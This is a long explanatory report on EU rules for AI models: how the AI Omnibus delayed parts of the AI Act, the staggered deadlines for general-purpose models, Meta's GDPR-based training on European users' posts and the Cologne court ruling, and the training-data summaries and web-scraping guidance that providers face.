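| Ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
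| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
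| The same marking, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The AI Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act, but it did not change the duties of general-purpose model makers or the date from which the Commission could fine them. Only one of the delays, on marking, was specifically for generative AI. It gave providers of existing image generators, chatbots and similar systems four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add marks that software can detect, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market".

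The AI Act's older wording already gave existing high-risk systems that public authorities use until 2 August 2030 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows by presenting it alongside the new wording. The law firm Cooley misreads the change when it lists this date as a further extension from 2026.

### The dispute over the delay

The main argument for delay is the lack of finished technical standards. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. A harmonised standard is supposed to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer can test. The key standards were not ready in 2026, so a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, build its compliance system around the guess, and perhaps rebuild it when the standard arrived.

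Recital 40 of the AI Omnibus cites "a significant increase in implementation costs" that would not justify keeping the original date, but it gives no figure. It also cites missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, Orrick, also gives technical standards as a reason for the extension. It adds that the Commission must now ask the standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws.

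Opponents can reply that the institutions are excusing their own lateness. The member states had to set up the national authorities, and the Commission was responsible for much of the missing guidance. The delay harms people such as job applicants whom a faulty recruitment tool rejects, rather than the institutions responsible for it. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS voiced concern about the postponement because AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible.

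Some systems can remain exempt from the high-risk rules after the delay ends. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. The AI Omnibus clarified that having one unit on the market is enough. If a firm sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. For tools of this kind, the sixteen-month postponement therefore gave every product launched in those months an exemption with no fixed end. How much this matters depends on how often firms redesign their products and on what counts as a significant change. Software changes often, so many of the exemptions may be short.

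Lawmakers could also have chosen a milder solution for high-risk systems, following the precedent of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice for those models was late too, but the duties still applied on schedule, with a year's grace from fines. The same approach would have been harder for high-risk systems because authorities in 27 countries would have had to be lenient with thousands of firms, whereas one regulator could promise leniency to a modest number of model makers. Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an outside body before anyone may sell them, and a grace period from fines doesn't help a company that can't find a body to certify its product.

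The AI Omnibus postponed two kinds of duties together. The case for some delay was strong for duties that companies could not meet. It was weaker for duties that they could meet without a finished standard, such as keeping logs or assigning a person to oversee the system.

### Three models, three deadlines

The duties and fines for general-purpose models start at different times, and older models have a separate deadline. Which deadline applies depends on when a model was first released on the EU market, so a model released in the United States in March 2025 but in the EU only that September counts as a September model.

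| Released in the EU | The duties bind from | A fine is possible from | Time from release to a possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 28 to 29 months |
| September 2025 | The day of release | 2 August 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| October 2026 | The day of release | The day of release | None |

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. The article sets no earlier deadline, although one could argue that providers have to start taking those steps sooner. A legal commentary on LexBlog also dates enforcement for existing models to August 2027.

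The Commission's guidelines interpret this exception broadly. They treat everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, the first stage that gives the model its general abilities, as work on the same model. If the company fine-tunes its March 2025 model in November 2026 and sells the result under a new version number, it still has until August 2027 to comply. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, which would not get the extra time. Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. The Commission also does not expect the provider to retrain an old model where that is impossible, or to recover information about the training data where that would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and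 training summary.

This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. A court might not accept a reading that lets a company keep refining an old model for two years without publishing a training summary. But the reading follows from the Commission's broad notion of a model, and the exception expires in August 2027 in any case.

A company that released a general-purpose model in September 2025 had to have its documentation, copyright policy and training summary in place at release, but the Commission could not fine it for another ten or eleven months. If the model posed systemic risk and the company was already training or planning it on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected a notification within two weeks of that date, before the release.

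The Commission says in its guidelines that it will use fines against providers who are "not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. A company that was in breach in autumn 2025 because it had not published its summary, but did so in July 2026, therefore seems unlikely to be fined. One that still had no summary in August is in a worse position. Under the Act, the size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, and the guidelines leave open whether the months before August 2026 count.

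**October 2026**
The duties and the possibility of a fine began at the same time. For a model with systemic risk, the duty to notify the Commission begins before release. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the computation needed for training before they start the large training run, so the notification may be due months before the model exists.

The oldest of the three models thus has the longest protection from fines, although people have used it the longest. This is because a company may be unable to reconstruct what went into a model it trained years ago, whereas it can plan its record-keeping for a future one.

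### From ChatGPT's release to the first power to fine

The Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, about three years and eight months (1,341 days) after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Act was not yet in force for the first 610 of those days. The other 731, more than half, were a waiting period that lawmakers chose. The gap is a year longer for models that have been on the market since ChatGPT's release, because Article 111(3) rules out fines over them until August 2027.

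The GDPR applied throughout this period, and the Italian order came on day 120. Data-protection authorities could already pursue all the concerns the Garante raised, from the legal ground for training to the lack of age checks, so the AI Act's timetable does not explain any failure to act on them.

But a data-protection authority has power only over the processing of personal data. It could not require OpenAI or any other provider to give downstream firms technical documentation or to adopt a copyright policy. The GDPR would have required a report of the theft of a model's parameters only if they contained personal data, and whether they do is disputed.

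The most serious omission concerns dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A model can help someone write malicious software without revealing anything about an identifiable person, and the GDPR does not empower any authority to make the provider test for this. The AI Act did not require model providers to run such tests until August 2025, and the Commission could not fine companies that skipped them for another year.

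## Meta's training on European users' posts

The Italian case left open whether a company may train a model on people's personal data without their consent. Unlike OpenAI, Meta raised the question with its regulator before it started. In March 2024 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead authority, that it planned to train its large language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. It relied on legitimate interest, so users who did not want their posts used would have to object.

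### The pause and the questions to the EDPB

On 6 June 2024 the privacy group noyb announced complaints in eleven member states and asked the authorities there to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. Four days later Meta said publicly that training would begin on 26 June, but it dropped that date later that month. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the authority told Meta of its concerns, and Meta replied that it would pause. The statement mentions no formal order.

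The national authorities had no shared position, and the DPC wanted one. Hamburg's authority, for example, had argued in July 2024 that large language models are not personal data. On 4 September the DPC put four questions to the EDPB, which answered them on 17 December. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers when a model counts as anonymous, how a company can rely on legitimate interest to train and use a model, and what follows if the training was unlawful. It is guidance for the authorities and does not decide any case, including Meta's.

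### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Meta needs a legal ground for the training whether or not the trained model is anonymous, but anonymity affects how the GDPR applies to the model afterwards. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so if every trained model were anonymous, nobody could demand that a company erase their data from one. Every firm that ran a copy of a model would be handling strangers' personal data if no model were anonymous.

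The EDPB rejected both extremes. A model that someone has built to reproduce personal data, for instance by fine-tuning it on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate that person, can never be anonymous. With other models it depends on how much of the training data remains "absorbed" in the parameters and whether anyone can get it out. For every person in the training data, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

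- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, by working on the parameters;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider every means that the company or others, including people who were never supposed to have the model, are reasonably likely to use. A model that only a company's employees can access may therefore need less protection than one that anybody can download.

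The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests looking at which sources the company left out, how it filtered the data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the result. Authorities should also ask how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to establish whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Good results show resistance only to the attacks the company tried. If the authority finds the documentation unconvincing, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

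Output filters help only with queries. Meta has published the parameters of many of its Llama models. If it did the same with a model trained on European posts, the filters in its own apps would not apply to downloaded copies.

The Opinion relied on general guidance on anonymisation from 2014. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, would update that guidance and were open for comment until 30 October 2026. Following recent case law of the EU's Court of Justice, the draft makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. A model could therefore be anonymous for a firm that receives a copy, but not for Meta, which still has the posts and can compare them with the model's output.

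This relative view gives companies only limited help. A firm that lacks the skill to extract data cannot call the data anonymous if it could easily hire someone who has that skill. A contract that forbids extraction is not enough either, since the EDPB accepts contractual terms only as a supplement to technical measures. If the firm is likely to pass the data on to someone who can identify people, the data count as personal data for the firm too. It would be hard to argue that an openly published model is anonymous for anybody if one capable attacker can extract names from it.

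The draft also treats data as anonymous if they meet three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record, link the data to other data about the same person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone. Data that fail a criterion need closer examination but are not automatically considered personal.

For language models the criterion on inference matters most, because a model does not usually contain records that anyone could isolate. If a model infers that a man supports his home town's football club because most people there do, that generalisation about the town does not make the model personal data. It is different if the model reveals that he has written about his depression and could not have done so without his post. One test the EDPB proposes is to train the model without a person's records and see whether it can still make the inference. For a large language model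 that would mean a second training run, which no developer will do for each of its users. The draft allows other evidence, such as tracing how the model made the inference or showing that it could have come from general knowledge.

The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and quicker. It adds that anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. This is a problem for a company that has published a model, because it cannot recall the copies.

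### If the training was unlawful

If an authority finds the training unlawful and the company cannot separate the unlawfully processed data from the rest, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, so the authority should consider whether a milder one, such as retraining, would correct the infringement.

The consequences for later use of the model depend on who uses it and on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB distinguishes these situations:

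| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| The company that trained the model uses it, and the model contains personal data | The authority decides case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the unlawful training counts in that assessment. |
| Another company uses the model, and it contains personal data | That company must check, in proportion to the risk, where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. |
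| The model is anonymous before anyone puts it to use | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not taint its use. The GDPR still applies to new personal data, such as what users type in. |

A firm that builds a tutoring chatbot on somebody else's model therefore can't treat the training as entirely the supplier's responsibility. But a small firm probably couldn't examine a training run it had no part in, and the Opinion mainly calls for a check for obvious warning signs.

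The last row seems to give companies a reason to train first and anonymise afterwards, but the EDPB limits this risk by letting authorities act against the original training even after anonymisation, with powers that extend to the model. The company would also have to prove that the model is anonymous. National law may be stricter. Italy's data-protection code, for example, forbids the use of unlawfully processed data.

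### The 2025 launch and the Cologne judgment

After the Opinion, Meta sent the DPC a revised plan. The DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations. Meta then simplified its objection form, made it work inside the apps and in every country, gave users longer notice, and added measures to remove identifying details from the posts. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that training would start on 27 May.

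The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*, and on 12 May asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the launch. It examined the case only summarily, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, is the most detailed application of the Opinion's three steps to Meta's facts.

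The case concerned public posts, comments, photos, videos and sound recordings from the active accounts of adults and of institutions such as schools and clubs. Meta also planned to use people's conversations with its AI, but the claimant left these out of its application.

The EDPB accepts an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative, and gives a conversational assistant as an example. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions, plan a holiday or help with writing, and that was familiar with regional customs. The judges accepted this as a legitimate interest, as did the Hamburg data-protection commissioner, who appeared at the hearing.

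The court also considered whether the training was necessary. Under the Opinion, training on personal data is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose just as effectively. The consumer organisation suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only conversations with Meta's AI, and argued that Meta had to justify using each item of data. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It added that it must not impose requirements nobody could meet, because legitimate interest could then never justify AI training. It thought scraping text from the web would have been worse for the people concerned, because Meta's safeguards would not have worked there. The Hamburg commissioner agreed in principle that the training was necessary but had doubts about especially intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers. The court thought Meta had addressed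 these doubts by removing identifying details.

Most of the dispute was about the balancing test. Anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines, so the judges thought that training on them would seldom cause new social or professional harm, which weighed in Meta's favour. But they acknowledged that a model can memorise personal data and reproduce it, and that Meta can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

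Users' ability to keep their posts out of the training weighed heavily in Meta's favour. They had about six weeks before it began to make their posts private or fill in the objection form. The EDPB counts an opt-out before training as an additional safeguard if people can use it without giving grounds. Meta's form, as the court described it, came close to that, since any user in doubt was free to object.

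The form did much less for people who appear in other people's posts. For example, the dental practice might post a photo of its receptionist, who has no account, on its public Facebook page. The court conceded that an objection protects such a person only if the account holder makes it. It also noted that institutions could not object at all, so the practice would have to take the photo out of public view. The same gap affects children, because Meta excluded minors' accounts but parents and kindergartens also post pictures of children. The court considered this and Meta's precautions against using such data, and still found the safeguards sufficient overall.

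The court was stricter about users' expectations, finding that they could expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's original announcement. Meta had not shown that users had any reason to expect it for older posts. Yet Meta told Facebook users by e-mail that it would use all the public information they had shared since creating their accounts. The court still refused the injunction for the older posts, so the lack of expectation was not decisive.

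Even the June 2024 date is open to challenge, because Meta withdrew the plan soon after announcing it and, according to the EDPB, informing people of something is not enough by itself to make them expect it. However, the DPC notes that Meta sent specific notifications to all users in 2024 and again in 2025, which is far more than adding a paragraph to a privacy policy.

The consumer organisation also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms that forbids them to combine personal data from different services without consent. The court held that "combining" means deliberately linking the same person's Facebook and Instagram data, and that putting fragments from both services into one unstructured training set does not qualify. The court acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and it could not consult the Commission or the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

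The judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it settles only the application for an injunction. A court hearing the full case could still decide differently.

### Sensitive data

The ruling is most vulnerable on the GDPR's special categories of data, for which legitimate interest is not enough. The EDPB's Opinion doesn't address them beyond a reminder of the case law. It quotes a 2023 judgment concerning Meta itself, in which the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one sensitive item in it is not covered by an exception. Millions of public posts will contain many such items.

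heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the Cologne court applied the exception for manifestly public information to users who reveal something sensitive about themselves in a public post, and used a different argument for everyone else. The exception plausibly covers a user who writes about his own depression on a public profile. But the Court of Justice requires authorities to establish that he intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to everyone. A user who had never looked at the privacy settings might not meet that standard.

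The exception cannot apply if the man's sister writes about his illness. In such cases, the court held that the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set, though the judges were not entirely sure of this. The Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to search engines, which must examine a sensitive result when somebody complains about it. However, a search engine can then remove the link, whereas Meta cannot easily undo a post's influence on a model it has already trained, even if it deletes the post from its dataset. The man may also never learn that there was anything to object to.

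### Opt-out or consent

Meta's best argument is that it offered people more control than most companies that train on public text. Because it has a direct relationship with its users, it could notify them individually and give them an objection form, which a firm that scrapes the web cannot do. It waited almost a year, changed its plans at the regulator's request and excluded private posts. An assistant for Europeans needs to learn how Europeans write, and public posts are an obvious source. Freshfields found the court's reasoning convincing and noted that Meta had worked closely with the DPC and other authorities.

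noyb, which sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025, thinks that the company should have asked for consent. Meta could have put a yes-or-no question in the same notifications it used to announce the opt-out. It would then have trained on the posts of people who agreed, and silence would have meant no. Under the opt-out, silence meant yes, although the court itself accepted that the average user can hardly judge the technical questions behind the decision. A user who finds out a year later can stop further use but cannot get the old posts out of a finished model. noyb can also point to the 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

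Meta could answer that too few people would opt in, or that those who did would not be representative of how Europeans write. That may be true, but Meta has to prove necessity, and full proceedings would test its claim more thoroughly than the eleven days of proceedings in May did. Users also cannot consent on behalf of other people who appear in their posts, such as the receptionist in the photo, so even the opt-in system noyb prefers would need another legal basis for using those people's data, or a good filter to remove it.

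Meta seems to have the stronger case for recent posts by adults who received a notification and did not object. Its case is weaker for posts from before June 2024 and weakest for sensitive information about third parties.

### Why the AI Act supplies no legal ground

The Cologne court also looked in the AI Act for a more specific legal ground for training on user data and found none. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact, and under recital 63, which the court cites, the Act should not be read as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. The Commission has since proposed adding a rule on AI training to the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

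Meeting the duties in Article 53 would not help Meta either. Its terms of use give it a copyright licence for what users upload, so it may well have the photographer's permission to use the picture at the dental practice, but the receptionist in it has not agreed to anything. Meta can also document how it filtered the posts and name Facebook and Instagram in its public summary, but neither would show that it was entitled to use the posts.

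The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to declare that those systems comply with data-protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account, but that it does not prove compliance.

### What the lead-authority system did to the speed

A single regulator's objections stopped Meta's training across Europe before it had begun. In the ChatGPT case, the Garante intervened only after OpenAI had trained its model, and its order applied only in Italy. Meta started training eleven months later than planned. The EDPB's Opinion took up about three and a half of those months.

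The same arrangement slowed anyone who wanted a binding answer. Authorities elsewhere could send the DPC comments and warn the public. In April 2025 the Maltese authority, the IDPC, raised serious privacy concerns in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025), and Ísland.is told Icelanders to object quickly in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025). Hamburg went further and opened urgent proceedings shortly before the launch, according to press reports cited by Taylor Wessing (2025), but it sought only a ban of at least three months for people in Germany. Meta began training on 27 May as planned.

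Before the launch the DPC neither prohibited the training nor declared it lawful. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentary, read the DPC's statement as implying that it did not object to legitimate interest. The DPC does not say this in the statement, which lists Meta's improvements and requires a report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards work. Since there was no draft decision, the other authorities had nothing to object to formally, and the EDPB had no dispute to settle.

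Courts are not part of the one-stop shop. Under the GDPR, people can sue in the country where they live, and organisations can bring some cases on their behalf. This allowed a consumer group to get a judgment within eleven days, whereas the DPC's review had taken more than a year. But the examination was hurried, and the judges could not refer their doubts to the Court of Justice.

The DPC has since used the same method with LinkedIn, which told it in March 2025 that it wanted to start training on members' data in early November. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) again describes a review of the company's documents, a list of risks and a set of recommendations. LinkedIn planned to launch about eight months after first notifying the DPC, compared with fourteen for Meta, and this time the DPC already had the EDPB's Opinion to work from.

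## The training-data summary and the rules on web scraping

Meta and LinkedIn could notify users before training on their posts. A company that scrapes the open web usually cannot notify the people whose pages it copies, so they mostly depend on what it publishes. The AI Act's training-data summary and the GDPR's public notice describe the same crawl but can give readers very different information.

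### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* determines what a "sufficiently detailed" summary means in practice. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary began to apply.

The provider first identifies itself and the model and describes the data in broad terms. For text, images, audio and video, it ticks one of three size ranges each. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the amount of text used by two providers in that range could differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

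It then lists its sources. How much it must disclose depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public ready-made datasets, such as Common Crawl | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it has any, and of what type |
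| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages that it or its contractor scraped | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |

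The last part of the summary covers how the provider respects copyright holders' reservations against text and data mining and keeps illegal content out of the training data.

The domain list is the most specific item in the summary. A large company that scraped a million domains would have to name the 100,000 that supplied the most content. Small and medium-sized firms name 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped a million would name 1,000. The list leaves out the addresses of individual pages and anything the provider took from a ready-made dataset, so a company that got the same million domains from Common Crawl would only have to name Common Crawl.

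Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works they used. The European Commission explains that it asks for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights, and otherwise protects trade secrets. It requires little detail about licensed data because the rights-holders are parties to the contracts. That makes sense for copyright but less for privacy, since licensed data can include information about other people. For example, if a local newspaper licenses its archive to an AI company, the neighbours described in a report on a planning dispute are not parties to the contract.

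The AI Office can demand corrections to a deficient summary, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

### What the draft guidelines ask of scrapers

The template leaves it to other laws to determine whether the scraping is lawful. For personal data, the EDPB addresses this question in its draft Guidelines 03/2026, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and took comments on until 30 October. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape for generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped.

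A company that trains a model on a dataset scraped by another company is normally the controller for the training, while the company that scraped the data is the controller for the collection. The first company therefore needs its own legal ground for the training, even if it never ran a crawler. If two companies jointly decide to build a model and what to scrape for it, they are jointly responsible, whichever of them does the scraping.

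The EDPB warns commercial firms not to rely routinely on the exception that excuses them from notifying people individually when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Firms must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on those people of not knowing. They make this assessment for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards.

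In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects social media and forum pages going back twenty years, without direct identifiers. The pages may concern millions of people, and the developer does not have to contact them. In another example, a developer collects two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and e-mail addresses, and has to inform every one of them.

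The public notice that replaces individual notices must cover the purposes, the legal basis, the categories of data and people's rights, and identify the sources as precisely as possible. If the company cannot feasibly list every source, it should list as many as it can, describe the kinds it has left out and explain why. The EDPB also recommends publishing the domains and URLs in searchable form, with collection dates.

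**Collecting less.** The GDPR does not forbid training on huge amounts of data, but a company may collect only the personal data it needs. Before it starts scraping, it should:

- consider synthetic data, define precise collection criteria and map the data it expects to find;
- filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations;
- leave out sites that typically contain sensitive material or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks whose users are mainly minors;
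- leave out sites that clearly refuse scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans.

During and after collection, the organisation scraping the data should remove data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and anonymise or replace other personal data where feasible. Format filters are easy to run and catch a lot of personal data, but they miss details written in ordinary prose, such as a paragraph about somebody's divorce in a blog post.

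**Accuracy.** According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the draft recommends preferring official sources to second-hand ones, timestamping the data, and spot-checking random samples before training. Timestamps are useful because a page that was correct when written can be wrong five years later. The rest of the advice suits a small, targeted dataset better than a crawl of the open web, where most pages have no official version to compare them with.

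**Sensitive data.** The EDPB thinks a 2019 Court of Justice judgment may help companies that collect health data and other special categories of data only incidentally. The court held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, a company that could not have identified a health detail before scraping it might be excused for collecting it. The company would have to filter data before collection, delete any sensitive data it finds afterwards, test whether the model reveals such data, and monitor the outputs after release. The EDPB wants companies to examine case by case whether the analogy holds.

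### A blogger looks for her own posts

Suppose a retired teacher in Portugal has written a blog under her own name since 2014. It has its own domain and an e-mail address on the contact page. In 2025 a large AI company scrapes the blog during a crawl of the open web, and in 2026 the company releases a model.

She looks first at the company's public summary. She will find her domain there if it is among the top 10% by amount of content, which is possible because she has written hundreds of posts and many sites contribute only a page or two. If she had used a blogging platform that gives each user a subdomain, she would find only the platform's name. If the company took her posts from Common Crawl, she would find only Common Crawl. She could search that archive for her blog, but she still would not know whether the company had filtered out her pages before training.

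A reader of the summary can therefore only infer whether their data was used. *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* (Dehshiri, 2025) gives the example of a summary that lists x.com as a major source for 2021 to 2023. Someone who posted there in those years could reasonably suspect that the company had used their posts, but could not prove it.

Because the teacher holds the copyright in her posts, she can also ask the company whether it scraped a particular site whose domain is not on the published list. The European Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from rights-holders, but they don't have to.

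Under Article 14 of the GDPR, the company must tell her much more: who it is, why and on what legal ground it uses her data, what kinds of data it has, where they came from, how long it will keep them, and what rights she has, including the right to complain to an authority.

It is less clear whether the company must e-mail this to her, because her case falls between the EDPB's examples. She is named and easy to reach, like the members of the closed group, but she is one person among millions. The company weighs the effort for the dataset as a whole, so her contact page probably does not help her. However, the developer that the EDPB excuses from individual notices had also excluded pages that directly identify people, so a company that keeps blogs written under real names cannot simply cite that example.

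The two documents also appear at different times. The summary is due when the model goes on the market, which is too late for her to keep her posts out of the training data. The GDPR information is normally due within a month of collection, which may well be before training. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, reads the draft as requiring opt-outs even before collection. Such opt-outs would help only people who knew that a particular company was about to scrape their data.

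Neither document gives the teacher a right to object or to have her posts erased. Those rights come from the GDPR itself, and as Dehshiri points out, Article 53 adds no individual rights. But the summary can support a request for access or a complaint, and so can the notice. She might proceed as follows:

1. She asks for a copy of her data and cites the summary. The company may reply that it has no need to identify people in its dataset and cannot find her. Article 11 of the GDPR allows this answer only until she supplies information that identifies her, and the address of her blog should be enough.
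2. She objects to the use of her posts and asks the company to erase them from its dataset.
3. If it refuses, she complains to the Portuguese data-protection authority.

By then the company has already trained the model. She can realistically expect the company only to leave her posts out of the training data for its next model, and perhaps to filter what the current one reveals about her.

Her brother, whose divorce she once wrote about, is worse off. He has the same GDPR rights but no copyright in the post, and he would have to think to look for her domain rather than his own name.

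### One set of records, two levels of detail

A company can prepare much of the AI Act summary and the GDPR notice from one log of its crawl. For each page, the log would need to include the address, the date, the amount of text and the site's robots.txt instructions at the time. The company can add up the text per domain for the summary and publish the addresses and dates for the notice. It can also use the log to find the teacher's posts when she objects.

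Honouring robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, helps a provider comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. Under the AI Act, a provider needs a policy for respecting copyright reservations, and in the training-data summary it describes how its crawler treats signals like robots.txt. Under the draft guidelines, skipping sites that refuse scraping is part of collecting no more data than necessary. Ignoring a refusal also weakens the provider's case in the balancing test, since people on such a site have less reason to expect scraping. However, the absence of a robots.txt file does not count as consent.

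The file protects privacy only indirectly, because the site's operator controls it. The teacher can block crawlers from her own domain, but her brother and the users of a forum do not have that control.

The two laws diverge on how much the company must publish:

| | AI Act summary | GDPR notice, according to the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped sites | Top 10% of domains by amount of content | As complete a list as possible |
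| Addresses of pages | Voluntary | Good practice |
| Accepted reason for gaps | Trade secrets, which the template already takes into account | Impossibility or disproportionate effort |
| Legal ground and people's rights | Not included | Required |

A company that treats its choice of sources as a trade secret can leave 90% of its domains out of the summary, but it would struggle to justify leaving them out of its GDPR notice. It has to rank all of its domains to find the top 10%, so it can hardly claim that listing them would be too much work. The European Commission says that the summary does not replace the information required by data-protection law, so publishing the shorter list does not excuse leaving domains out of the notice.

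Companies have a counterargument in recital 61 of the GDPR, which accepts general information about the origin of data when a company cannot say where a particular person's data came from because it used various sources. The guidelines are only a draft, and a court might find that they demand more detail than Article 14 does.

### What the large providers have published

The published summaries fall short even of the AI Act's lower standard. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for the top 10% of domains, it gives only kinds of site, such as legal and government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites". The last group could cover much of the web, including the teacher's blog.

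OpenAI says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain how that was possible. The template allows only a yes or no answer on whether a provider has licensing agreements with rights-holders, but OpenAI added and ticked a box marked "Other".

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. In the domain field, Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference works and mathematics sites, and says the data include domains ending in .com, .org and .net. The template also asks for the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic data. Anthropic gives only the types of model, while OpenAI names three of its own models.

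The companies differ on robots.txt. OpenAI says it designed its crawler to respect these files. If a site refuses its crawler, OpenAI also takes steps to apply that refusal to the site's text in public web datasets, so the teacher might be able to keep OpenAI from using Common Crawl's copy of her blog. Anthropic says its crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate", but doesn't say when that is, and mentions no similar step for third-party datasets.

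The Commission's instructions for the field plainly call for a list, though providers could argue that the Act requires a narrative summary. The Commission also weighed trade secrets when it settled on 10%, which weakens the argument that a list of 100,000 domains would reveal too much to competitors.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the summaries. They turned the template into 242 questions and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to important questions. They then used the scores to calculate one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

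In January 2026, researchers found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents about other models. The Swiss project Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft had not labelled that document a public summary, and because the model came out before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to publish one. Still, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

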